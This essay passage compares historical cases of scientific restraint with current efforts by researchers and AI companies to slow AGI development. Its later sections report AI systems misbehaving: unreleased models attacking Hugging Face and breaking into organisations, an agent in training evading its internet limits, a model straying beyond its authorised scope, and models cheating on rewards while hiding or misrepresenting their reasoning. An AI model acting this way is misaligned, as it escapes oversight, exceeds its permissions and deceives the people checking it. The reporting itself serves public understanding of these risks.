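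German scientists wrongly concluded that carbon was unsuitable and relied on a rare form of hydrogen, but they could never obtain enough of it. Weart thinks Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. According to MIRI, Grace's more cautious report concluded that Szilárd had probably slowed the German project, but that this may not have mattered much because the project was far behind for other reasons.

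Szilárd asked physicists to stop publishing their research, but not to stop doing it. In 1939 he and Albert Einstein alerted President Roosevelt to the possibility of a bomb. The closest equivalent in AI is a company that keeps its methods secret from rivals while it continues to build. This secrecy protects the company's lead but does not give anyone more time to make AGI safe.

### Rotblat leaves the Manhattan Project

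Rotblat stopped working on the atomic bomb without anyone asking him to. According to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, he had joined the project only because he feared that Hitler might get a bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, then let slip that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then American allies. Shortly afterwards, in 1944, Rotblat learned that Germany had abandoned its bomb programme, and he left. Officials tried to portray him as a Soviet informant.

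The project went on without him, since one physicist among so many was easy to replace. It tested a bomb in July 1945, and the United States dropped two on Japan the following month. Fear of a German bomb had helped to start the project, yet the work continued when that fear proved groundless. By then the project had staff and money, and its leaders had a new rival in mind. This should discourage Americans who hope that their country would slow down if China turned out not to be racing to AGI.

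Rotblat later compared such work to an addiction. He said a scientist will "just go on for the sake of producing a gadget" and find a justification afterwards. An essay in Scientific American applies his words to AI research.

Scientists who stayed had little say over how the government used the bomb. Langosco (2022), in *Linkpost*, reviews a report by Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis on why Szilárd and others failed to influence those decisions. Langosco accepts that scientists who want influence need to understand the institutions they work in, but is not fully convinced that only decision-makers can reliably have influence. Rotblat had more effect outside the project. He campaigned against nuclear weapons for decades and shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Some people who resign from AI companies may hope to follow a similar path.

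### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In 1972 Berg's laboratory at Stanford joined DNA from a virus that causes cancer in animals to DNA from *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium. The obvious next step was to put the combined DNA into living *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, a scientist outside the laboratory, worried that the altered bacteria might infect people. Berg was annoyed and skeptical, but he consulted colleagues and put the experiment on hold.

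The following year Herbert Boyer described a method that made it much easier to combine DNA from any two organisms. The scientists who heard him at a conference were excited but alarmed, and voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to examine the risks. In July 1974 a committee led by Berg asked biologists to hold off on three types of experiment until an international meeting could discuss them. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) found that everyone complied, although some disagreed with the request and nobody could enforce it.

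Seven months later, a conference at Asilomar, in California, replaced the moratorium with stricter precautions for riskier experiments and a continued ban on a few. James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, had signed the call for a moratorium but soon changed his mind and voted against the recommendations. The National Institutes of Health, which funded most of the research, made the guidelines a condition of its grants. Companies were free to ignore them but followed them more strictly than most universities did.

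Several things made the request easier to accept. Berg's committee kept the list of experiments short to make agreement more likely, and the people asking were leaders in the field who would be giving up experiments of their own. Many biologists also feared that the government would regulate them if they did not regulate themselves. On the last night of the conference, a law professor frightened them with a talk about who would be liable if the research hurt anyone.

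They were less good at judging their own work. Berg, Watson and Maxine Singer, one of the conference's organisers, all noticed that scientists tended to think their own experiments were safe even when they agreed that other people's might not be. Pollack admitted he would probably have explained away his worries if his own work had been at stake. The best person to persuade a researcher may therefore be a colleague from a neighbouring laboratory, who understands the work but has no stake in it.

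The danger turned out to be almost non-existent, so nobody knows whether the guidelines would have prevented a disaster. Grace imagines organisms that escape once a month and precautions that halve the chance of an outbreak. If the organisms cause a brief stomach ache, the precautions solve half the problem. If a single escape would destroy civilisation, they delay the disaster by about a month. The biologists had developed a strain of *E. coli* that they thought could not survive outside the laboratory, but it was hardier than they believed.

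It is also unclear whether they would have given up the research for good. Grace points out that giving it up would have been a far greater sacrifice than waiting for a conference, and a significant minority of participants believed that nobody should ever constrain science.

### The call not to create mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms that are mirror images of each other. Living things build proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Immune systems recognise molecules largely by shape, so they might fail to detect it, and the viruses and other microbes that limit ordinary bacterial populations might be unable to attack it.

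Biologists once looked forward to making mirror organisms. *Regenesis*, a book by George Church and Ed Regis, proposed that mirror life could not affect other living things and would be safe to experiment with, and that it might support industries immune to infection. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded $3 million to a team that hoped to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells", as Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* recounts. The biochemist Kate Adamala was among those working towards them.

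In December 2024 Adamala, Church and 36 other scientists reversed course on mirror life. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) called for a broad discussion of the dangers, and a 299-page technical report set out the evidence. The group asked that nobody create mirror organisms without compelling evidence that they would be safe, and that researchers not pursue work with that aim. According to *Policy Forum* (2024), the group's members had at first been sceptical that the risk was so great. They were persuaded by their own analysis, which relied mostly on existing experiments and established biology, and not by anyone outside the field.

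The group still wanted research on mirror molecules to continue. These molecules cannot reproduce, and they may make longer-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. The group thought its proposal would hold back very little useful science. *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria* stresses that these organisms also offer opportunities, and that the discussion has dwelt on the dangers. But by 2025 John Glass, another signatory, could say that "pretty much everyone agrees" that creating mirror life is a very bad idea.

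Members of the group set up the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund to continue the discussion, and the fund organised international meetings. Researchers, funders and policymakers later signed an appeal against creating mirror life. Some of the organisers argue in Think Global Health that "scientific self-restraint is not enough" because a determined person could still build a mirror bacterium once the technology existed.

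Efforts in 2026 have therefore moved towards enforcement. KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a news report in Russian, describes a strategy that RAND published in July for preventing anyone, anywhere, from creating mirror life. Specialists met in Singapore on 28 September to discuss the subject. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* proposes global rules and checks on orders for synthetic DNA and RNA. Ireland's *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026) reports that prevention is proving harder than one might expect, even with so much agreement.

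Nobody has made a mirror organism since the call, but the scientists had estimated that nobody would be able to for at least a decade. Holding back will be harder when a laboratory could succeed within a year or two.

### Which features AGI shares

| | Fission secrecy, 1939 | Manhattan Project, 1944 | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Mirror life, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups able to do the work | Two on the key experiment, others close | One very large project | Many laboratories in a small field | None yet |
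| Value at stake | Nuclear power and weapons | A weapon in wartime | Great for science, little for business so far | Possible scientific and industrial uses |
| Who raised the alarm | Szilárd, who had no job | Rotblat, to himself | Pollack, then leaders of the field | Leaders of the field |
| Could anyone test the hazard safely? | Partly, in small experiments | The danger was the purpose | Partly, with precautions | Only with separate molecules |
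| Was stopping temporary? | Yes, until publication was safe | No | Yes, until the conference | Only if evidence shows it is safe |
| How long it held | Under a month, then again from 1940 | The project never stopped | Seven months | Since December 2024, but untested |

AGI most resembles fission in the number of groups involved and the value at stake. A handful of companies lead, with others months behind, and investors and governments want what they are building. Joliot could end the 1939 pact alone, and one leading AI company could likewise end a pause.

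The alarm about AGI also began, like Szilárd's, with people the experts hardly knew. Grace noted in 2015 that AI researchers rarely led efforts to deal with the risk, whereas the call for a moratorium on recombinant DNA came from some of the best-known molecular biologists. AI has become more like the recombinant DNA case since Hinton and Bengio began to warn about the risk. Grace also saw a large difference in timing. The biologists at Asilomar were dealing with experiments they could already do, while people worried about AI were mostly preparing for dangers at least 15 years away, though few of them would now count on having that long.

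AGI is more like mirror life in how it can be tested. Researchers can study today's AI systems, as biologists can study mirror molecules, but they may not be able to test AGI itself without taking the risk they want to avoid. Advocates of a pause usually want it to be temporary, as Berg's moratorium was. But Berg's committee could promise a decision at a meeting within months, whereas nobody can say when researchers will know how to align AGI.

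Mirror bacteria could infect the people who made them, and nobody expects to gain power over rivals by releasing them. This argument from self-interest persuaded the people most eager to build them. The atomic bomb, however, was expected to bring victory to whoever had it first, so fear of it led physicists to work on it. AGI developers have both incentives, because they believe AGI could kill them but could also make them extraordinarily powerful.

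### Were the successes too easy?

One objection is that scientists have held back only when they had little to lose. The moratorium on recombinant DNA lasted seven months, when there was little industry to lose money. Mirror life has no products and may be decades away. Joliot, who expected nuclear power to be valuable, published his results, and the Manhattan Project continued after its original justification had gone. Even this limited restraint is unusual. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* found only six cases of voluntary restraint that seemed at all similar to AI, including Szilárd's and Asilomar. It also found that such efforts are more likely in a small field, which AI no longer is.

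Some scientists gave up more than the objection implies. Recombinant DNA was among the most exciting developments in biology, and the biologists who stopped had important experiments to do. Breit's committee kept physicists from publishing discoveries that could have made them famous, although the physicists were also helping their own side in a war.

Some Manhattan Project physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* recounts that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, later said it would have been better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to take that chance. The physicists' calculations reassured them, so we don't know whether the project would really have stopped. But Compton, at least, thought that a small enough group facing a clear enough danger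 to everyone should give up even the most valuable weapon in the world.

The best reply to the objection is that how much researchers lose by stopping depends on when people ask them to stop and how much they ask for. Berg's committee asked scientists to postpone a short list of experiments, and the opponents of mirror life did not ask researchers to stop working on mirror-image molecules. Berg believed that the campaign to ban recombinant DNA later lost its support because of the prospect of commercial products. He advised publicly funded scientists to reach an understanding with the public before companies become involved.

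It is too late to follow that advice for AI as a whole. Persuaders might still apply it to particular kinds of system that nobody sells yet, while leaving companies their existing products. But the boundary between useful and dangerous AI systems is less clear than the one between mirror molecules and mirror cells. Developers may also resist before they have anything to sell. Joliot's team had not built a reactor in 1939, but its hope of building one was among its reasons for refusing.

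## What convinced researchers have done

Rotblat left the Manhattan Project and spent decades campaigning against the weapons he had helped build. AI researchers who decide the field is moving too fast have usually made a less complete break. A few have resigned, sometimes to join or start another AI company. Others have stayed to argue from inside, and more than a thousand have signed public appeals.

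### Those who resigned

Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI systems, left Google in May 2023 at age 75. He had once expected machines to take 30 to 50 years or more to overtake human intelligence, but now expected it sooner. He wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this would affect Google, which he said had acted very responsibly. He told the New York Times that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have".

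There is no sign that Google changed its plans because Hinton left. But leaving gave him the freedom he wanted to warn people, and he attracted worldwide attention, as Glover would have expected of someone so eminent.

Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led Superalignment, OpenAI's team for aligning superintelligence, both left in May 2024. Leike wrote that he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities, that his team had struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build a safe AGI and made no similar complaints, although he had voted with other board members to dismiss Altman six months earlier. OpenAI then closed the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. It also set up a board safety committee that included Altman.

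Both men stayed in the race. Leike took a similar job at Anthropic, and Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence, whose only planned product is safe superintelligence. Their departures moved safety expertise from one developer to another and added a new competitor.

Another resignation from OpenAI led the company to change its contracts. Kokotajlo left in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. When journalists revealed these agreements a month later, OpenAI released former employees from them. People who left later could speak more freely, but this did not slow the company's research.

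Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 drew far more attention. Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives". TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) reports that he thought many people at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake. He wrote that people at Anthropic had taken it in, but believed they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly.

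*I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that Coxon's posts had 169 million views by 13 September, 28 times as many as Leike's resignation. Coxon was less eminent than Hinton, but it probably helped that senior colleagues supported him within hours. In *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) quote Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10 per cent and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads its work on scalable oversight, added that more senior employees were generally more worried.

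Coxon's accusation was mostly a prediction. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he expected companies under pressure to cut corners. After four months there, he was still two months short of receiving his first shares, so it is hard to accuse him of talking up Anthropic's value. But he kept his OpenAI shares. In November he called them "blood money" but said he liked money. After people ridiculed him, he promised to give the shares' whole value to AI safety organisations.

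Coxon's effect on his employer is hard to determine. Four days after he resigned, Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) found almost the same diagnosis in it as Coxon's. But the essay does not name Coxon, and Amodei attributes his change of mind to how fast AI has advanced since the middle of the year and to the July attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei did say, as paddo reports, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him". Coxon may have affected when the essay appeared or how many people read it, but nobody has shown that he changed what Anthropic trained.

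### Whether to leave or stay

Before he resigned, Coxon raised his concerns with his managers and considered moving to a safety job. Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?* quotes his reason for deciding against it: "Even working on safety at Anthropic felt like being complicit in the race". He also talked to Kokotajlo, a former colleague, who told him leaving was right.

Marks accepts most of what Coxon said about the danger, but he stays because he hopes his safety research will make extinction less likely. He doesn't claim the company is moving at the right speed. He thinks developers carry on because of commercial incentives and a belief that their rivals are less responsible, and that many of their staff "desperately want to slow down". The two men disagree about what one person should do in that situation. Coxon's position resembles Williams's view that people are specially responsible for what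 they do themselves, while Marks's resembles the utilitarian case for George taking the job.

One argument for staying is that departures remove the most careful people. The economist Albert Hirschman described the general problem in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When an organisation gets worse, the people who care most about its quality are often the first to leave, so it loses those who would have complained most effectively.

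Suppose that 30 of a company's 100 researchers would object to an unsafe training run. If ten of them resign and the company hires replacements with the same mix of views as the original staff, 23 objectors remain. If careful applicants avoid the company and none of the new staff would object, only 20 remain. If the loss of objectors makes a careful company careless, the chance of a safe first AGI in the example with ten projects falls from 22 to 18 per cent. This is slightly worse than the 19 per cent chance if the company had shut down.

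The argument is strongest for safety researchers and for anyone with a say in what the company does. It applies less to someone like Coxon, whose job was to make models more capable. When he left, the company lost a little capabilities research, and any vote he gave up was one among many. But the argument still counts against his decision to leave, because he could have withdrawn the same research by moving to a safety team and kept whatever influence he had inside the company.

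People who stay also have influence only because they could leave. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that the best researchers are so scarce that some have pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and an investor in OpenAI told her that the heads of AI companies must put safety first and embrace regulation to keep them. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned, and he was back within days. Many of them had shares whose value depended on his return, though, and staff with the same power may not use it to push for caution.

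Researchers and other employees told Curi that they had helped change OpenAI's politics. The company used to resist regulation, but it recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a bill on independent audits in California. Greg Brockman, its president, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a political group that some researchers had criticised. A spokesperson agreed that there was a lot of debate inside OpenAI but said that what the company saw in its own technology ultimately determined its positions. Political opposition to AI was also growing at the time, so some of the credit may belong to others. These changes all concern laws and donations, and none is a decision to train less.

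Companies also have limits on what they will tolerate. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. Whatever the facts of those cases, colleagues considering speaking out would have noticed the dismissals.

Google's staff have had mixed results with collective pressure. In 2018 they campaigned against the company's work on Project Maven, which helped the Pentagon analyse drone footage, and Google decided not to renew the contract. Andrias, in *The tech workers building AI are scared of it, too*, presents this as proof that tech workers have power when they act together. But in April 2026 more than 600 Google employees asked their chief executive to refuse all classified military work, and Google still agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for "any lawful use". Google DeepMind's British staff then voted to form a union, the first at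 a frontier developer. Both campaigns concerned particular customers, and a company that loses one customer runs less risk of falling behind its rivals than one that stops training new models.

This kind of pressure may also stop working soon. Lovely points out in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* that AI researchers are trying to automate their own jobs, and that if they succeed, their bargaining power will disappear before everyone else's. A researcher who plans to stay now and object later, when the danger is clearer, may find that the company no longer needs its researchers' consent.

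Coxon's case suggests that researchers who leave and those who stay can support each other, since a resignation may do more when people inside can use the attention it creates. Isaac and Conger, in *Doomsday conversations snowball at AI firms as workers urge caution*, saw messages in which Anthropic employees reacted to his posts. One wrote, "It's what we've all been saying", and another wrote that he "took the group chat public". Six people told the reporters that AI workers were now urging senior executives to pause until proper safeguards were in place.

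### What four public appeals asked for

A researcher who objects alone risks being ignored or dismissed, and a company that stops alone risks losing its place to a rival. Many researchers and companies might act if they were sure that enough others would. Open letters are partly attempts to solve this problem, since everyone can see who else has signed.

There have been four prominent public statements since 2023. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, organised a letter in March 2023 asking for a pause and a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on superintelligence. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction in May 2023. Employees of the frontier developers issued *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) in July 2026.

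| Appeal | Request | Signatories | From frontier developers | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | All AI laboratories stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months; governments impose this if they won't | Over 1,000 at first, later over 30,000 | A handful, including DeepMind researchers | No leading company announced such a pause |
| Risk statement, May 2023 | The world treats the risk of extinction from AI as a priority, like pandemics and nuclear war | Over 350 at first | Dozens, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Britain held an AI safety summit in November |
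| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | A ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it will be safe, and strong public support | Over 800 at first, later over 100,000 | Very few, and no head of a leading company | No government imposed a ban |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | The US government supports an international effort to develop the means of deliberately pacing automated AI development | 1,134 at first, 1,171 soon after | All of them | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it |

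The two appeals for developers to stop something attracted many signatures, but hardly any from the people who would have to stop. The heads of the leading companies signed the risk statement, which required nothing specific of them, and Amodei also signed the 2026 letter. This pattern may reflect the timing of the appeals as well as their wording. By July 2026 employees had seen far more capable systems than in 2023, and OpenAI had just disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Some who signed the 2026 letter might also have signed a stronger one.

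A signature alone is weak evidence of what someone will do. Musk signed the pause letter in the same month he registered xAI, which went on to train frontier models. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought a six-month pause was too little, and he called in TIME for governments to shut down large training runs worldwide and indefinitely.

The events in the last column of the table may have had little to do with the appeals. The British summit, for instance, came after a year in which ChatGPT had put AI on governments' agendas. The clearest result of the 2023 appeals was probably that politicians and journalists could no longer say that no serious AI researcher worried about extinction.

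### Why the 2026 letter did not ask for a pause

The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* expected AI systems to take over much of AI research soon, and thought this might speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the result. Yet they asked only for the option to slow down later, as Stan (2026) stresses in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. Some reports missed this, including ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a story from CNN, which said the signatories urged the government to slow development.

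The letter gives two reasons why a request for an immediate pause would probably have failed. Each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down by itself, and nobody yet has the technical and governance tools to slow everyone down together. The 2023 pause letter asked for a halt that outsiders could verify, but companies had no reliable way to check whether their rivals had complied. Automated AI research will be even harder to check because it can happen entirely inside a developer's own data centres.

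The law is also an obstacle. Isaac and Conger report that companies fear antitrust action if they agree among themselves to slow down, since agreements between rivals to hold back products are generally suspect under competition law. This helps explain why employees would appeal to the US government instead of their own managers.

A request for the means to pause is also easier to sign than a call for a pause. Someone who wants a pause now, someone who wants to save it for more capable systems, and someone who hopes never to need one can all agree that the world should be able to pause. A company head can sign without having to explain why the company is still training models. That makes the letter a poor measure of how many employees want to slow down. But if they later want to, the tools will need to be ready, and developing ways to monitor data centres in several countries could take years.

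One signatory, John Schulman, thought companies should begin before the government did. Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and is now chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed because the letter "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms".

Common knowledge matters because the heads of two companies can both want a slowdown and race anyway. Suppose the heads of companies A and B both prefer mutual restraint, but each sees only a 20 per cent chance that the other will hold back, below the one in three needed in the earlier stag hunt. Both race. If A's head learns in confidence what B's head prefers, A may still race, because B still expects A to race and so will race too. If both heads are told separately, neither knows whether the other has heard. Signing the same public statement removes that doubt.

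The same reasoning applies to staff. An employee who thinks that hardly anyone else is worried will keep quiet, and if everyone does so, they all stay mistaken. Those who signed the July letter can see more than a thousand names on it, including those of the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta's AI division. Marks could point to the letter when he supported Coxon six weeks later, and The New Republic's *Anthropic Insiders Casually Admit AI Could "Kill All Humans"* recounts that he included it with his own warning.

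Developers did become bolder in public. On the day the letter appeared, Altman said in a podcast interview that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". In September he told his staff that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, and when Amodei's essay came out he and Musk both endorsed it, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*. Coxon gave more credit to incidents like the Hugging Face attack, which he called "warning shots" that made informal agreements between American companies more thinkable, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*.

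The letter makes it common knowledge that many insiders want the option to coordinate a slowdown, but it contains no promise that any company will hold back if the others do. It may even have strengthened one of the beliefs that keep the race going. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, wrote beside his signature that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". A developer who reads this from a rival's employee has more reason to think the rival will go ahead, and in Tan's model, the size of the catastrophe no longer restrains a developer who is certain of that. A letter would reassure rivals more if its signatories also said what they would do once others agreed.

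### Pressure from outside the companies

In January 2024, about ten years after turning from outreach to technical research, MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research. It thought alignment research was extremely unlikely to succeed in time without an international halt, and it now wanted to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. This is nearly the reverse of its 2012 outreach to researchers, since governments would stop developers whether or not they agreed.

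Yudkowsky and Soares took the case to the general public in September 2025 with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller. They argue that developers grow AI systems through training instead of designing them, so nobody can choose the goals those systems end up with. They also argue that a superintelligence with even slightly alien goals would have no reason to keep people alive. Many careful researchers stay in their jobs because they believe it matters who builds superintelligence first. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree, because they think superintelligence would kill everyone whether its developer was responsible or reckless.

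That argument works only if a researcher is nearly certain of disaster. Hubinger, who puts the risk at more than 10 per cent, can agree that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence and still think a careful company would have better odds. There is little evidence about how the book affected people inside the companies. When explaining his decision, Coxon mentioned the speed of progress, the Hugging Face attack and the conversation with Kokotajlo.

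In the same month, Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco and demanded that the company stop racing. Michaël Trazzi went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's office in London with a smaller demand, that Hassabis publicly commit the company to stop developing frontier models if the other leading companies did the same. Trazzi ended his strike after about a week, and Reichstadter after about a month. Neither company met the demands.

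Trazzi's request was the better designed of the two. If Anthropic had stopped alone, it would have lost its position and the others would have been free to continue. A conditional commitment would have required nothing of Google DeepMind unless its rivals also agreed, and it would have created some of the common knowledge that a stag hunt requires. Hassabis later moved closer to Trazzi's position. Stephanie Chan, a Google researcher who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, listed him among the leaders who had publicly supported the ability to slow down. But supporting that ability commits him to less than Trazzi wanted, and nobody has shown that the hunger strike influenced him.

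The protests have since grown. In July 2026 hundreds of people marched to the offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind with a group called Stop the AI Race, which wants companies to pause training new models and governments to sign a treaty. The Los Angeles Times article *They built AI. Now Silicon Valley workers protest its threat to jobs* (2026) describes protesters standing outside Anthropic as employees walked in and out. One of them, Hunter Glenn, had lost his job as a copywriter soon after his employer began using AI, though he was more worried about civilisation than about jobs. A movement that combines the two grievances can become much larger than one concerned only with extinction. But AI company employees may dismiss it more easily if they think the protesters mainly want to protect their own jobs.

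Coxon had joined them by November. On the 19th, as Anthropic's shares began trading, valuing the company at more than a trillion dollars, he spoke outside its headquarters at a protest calling for a ban on AI systems that can build their own successors. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) quotes him as saying that "it's a political problem now, not a technical problem". He had appealed to researchers in his resignation posts ten weeks earlier, but now thought that only political action would slow the companies down and that there wasn't enough time for the safety research he would have preferred to do.

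### Staff who want training to stop

On the day Coxon resigned, Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, wrote that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast, and that he was "honestly not sure" (Slashdot, *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings*, 2026). By late November, many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies' most powerful unreleased models could be safely released, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report that drew on more than two dozen sources. Some thought the problem was fixable, but others said companies should stop training new models entirely.

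Her sources describe two technical difficulties. Developers train models through trial and error, rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models have become better at earning the reward by cheating. Researchers used to rely on reading the reasoning a model wrote before it acted, but the sources say the most advanced internal models sometimes hide that reasoning or write a misleading version for the people checking it. If so, researchers are losing one of their main ways of detecting the cheating.

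The companies are also debating a compromise in which they would keep training models but not release the strongest ones. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and the Hugging Face attack supports this, since unreleased models carried it out. Keeping models internal also wouldn't slow the race, because a developer could still use each model to help build the next. Outsiders would also know less about how close the developer was to AGI.

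The report is evidence that some employees want to stop, but it doesn't establish how many. Its sources are anonymous, and Mills does not say how many of them favour ending training or how many work at each company. Worried employees are also more likely than contented ones to talk to a journalist. The 1,171 people who signed in July gave their names, but they asked for much less.

Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and researchers feared that those executives would choose profits over safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even when that was costly, and that it had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to improve security. Six days later, Amodei disclosed a training delay in another essay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals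 training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Such a delay would not satisfy the employees who want no new models at all.

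## Getting companies to hold back

Worried employees now want things from OpenAI and Anthropic, some of which resemble promises the companies had already made. Both had published rules about when they would stop or give way. In 2026 both held back several times, and by the end of November their heads were asking for rules that would bind every developer.

### The promises

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI committed to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

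Under its Charter, OpenAI decides whether a rival shares its values and how close that rival is to AGI. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that if AI kept improving at its usual rate for another year or two, the likely result would be "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". An OpenAI employee who believed this and trusted Anthropic could argue that it was time to help the company. OpenAI went on competing, and the Charter does not oblige it to accept a rival's forecast or vouch for the rival's values.

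Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 set precautions for each level of danger and committed the company to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its models advanced faster than its precautions. The policy allowed looser restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a clearly bad actor was advancing so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. A later version also let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if another developer was creating a serious risk by proceeding without equivalent ones. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

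That exception covers most situations, because only one company can be well ahead of all the others, and often none is. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei himself says that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

OpenAI had added an exception of its own in April 2025, when it updated its Preparedness Framework, the rules it applies to dangerous capabilities. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions make it harder to relax the rules quietly, but OpenAI again judges whether it has met them.

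### Promises that depend on rivals

A company can more easily keep a promise to hold back only if its rivals do too, because the promise never requires it to fall behind them. Investors have less reason to object, and managers have less reason to look for a way out. Rodriguez (2026), in an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, explains that stopping alone sets a company back further as its rivals automate their research. If OpenAI paused for a month today, its competitors would gain about a month. A competitor that had automated all its research might gain several months in the same time.

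But if each company's promise depends on its rivals keeping theirs, one careless company can release all the others. Suppose that five companies promise to keep certain safeguards, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of dropping them in a given year. If the promises are unconditional, the expected number of companies without safeguards after a year is 0.5. If each company also drops its safeguards whenever another does, there is a 41 per cent chance that all five will, and the expected number rises to about two. OpenAI's clause is milder, since it permits a change but doesn't require one.

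A company's promise to slow down if its rivals do could help in a stag hunt. But if two companies each promise to stop once the other has stopped, both can keep their word without ever stopping. They also have to agree on a date to stop and a way to check that both have done so.

Anthropic said something similar in June 2026, around the time it published *When AI builds itself*, a post about how much of its research its own models now do. The company suggested a "global coordination mechanism" to slow or pause AI development, loosely modelled on treaties limiting nuclear missiles. The leading laboratories would have to take part and credibly show that they had slowed down. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubts that this was a genuine call to slow down. Tech Trenches' *Same Song,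 New Ticker*, a critical blog post, calls it "a pledge that never has to be kept", because at least one rival will always refuse. That may prove right, but it is also a reason to develop ways of verifying a slowdown, since without them nobody can tell whether such a pledge is sincere.

### What stopped in 2026

The table lists the main occasions in 2026 when either company held something back. Reinforcement learning, a term used in the table, is training by trial and error with rewards for success.

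| When | What the company held back | Trigger | How long, and what resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic: release of its Mythos model | The model's ability to find and exploit software flaws | About four months, then release |
| August | OpenAI: reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release, and its largest planned training run | The attack on Hugging Face, and the hacking ability of a new model, GPT-6 Astra | Two weeks for the first; the large run restarted on 28 August, and Astra's release began on 3 September |
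| August | Anthropic: hacking tests run by outside firms, and riskier kinds of reinforcement learning | Its models had broken into three organisations during tests | Several weeks for the training |
| September | OpenAI: nearly all training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | On 20 September an agent in training got around limits on its internet access | Until OpenAI was confident it had additional safeguards |
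| 28 September | OpenAI: the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | Indefinite |
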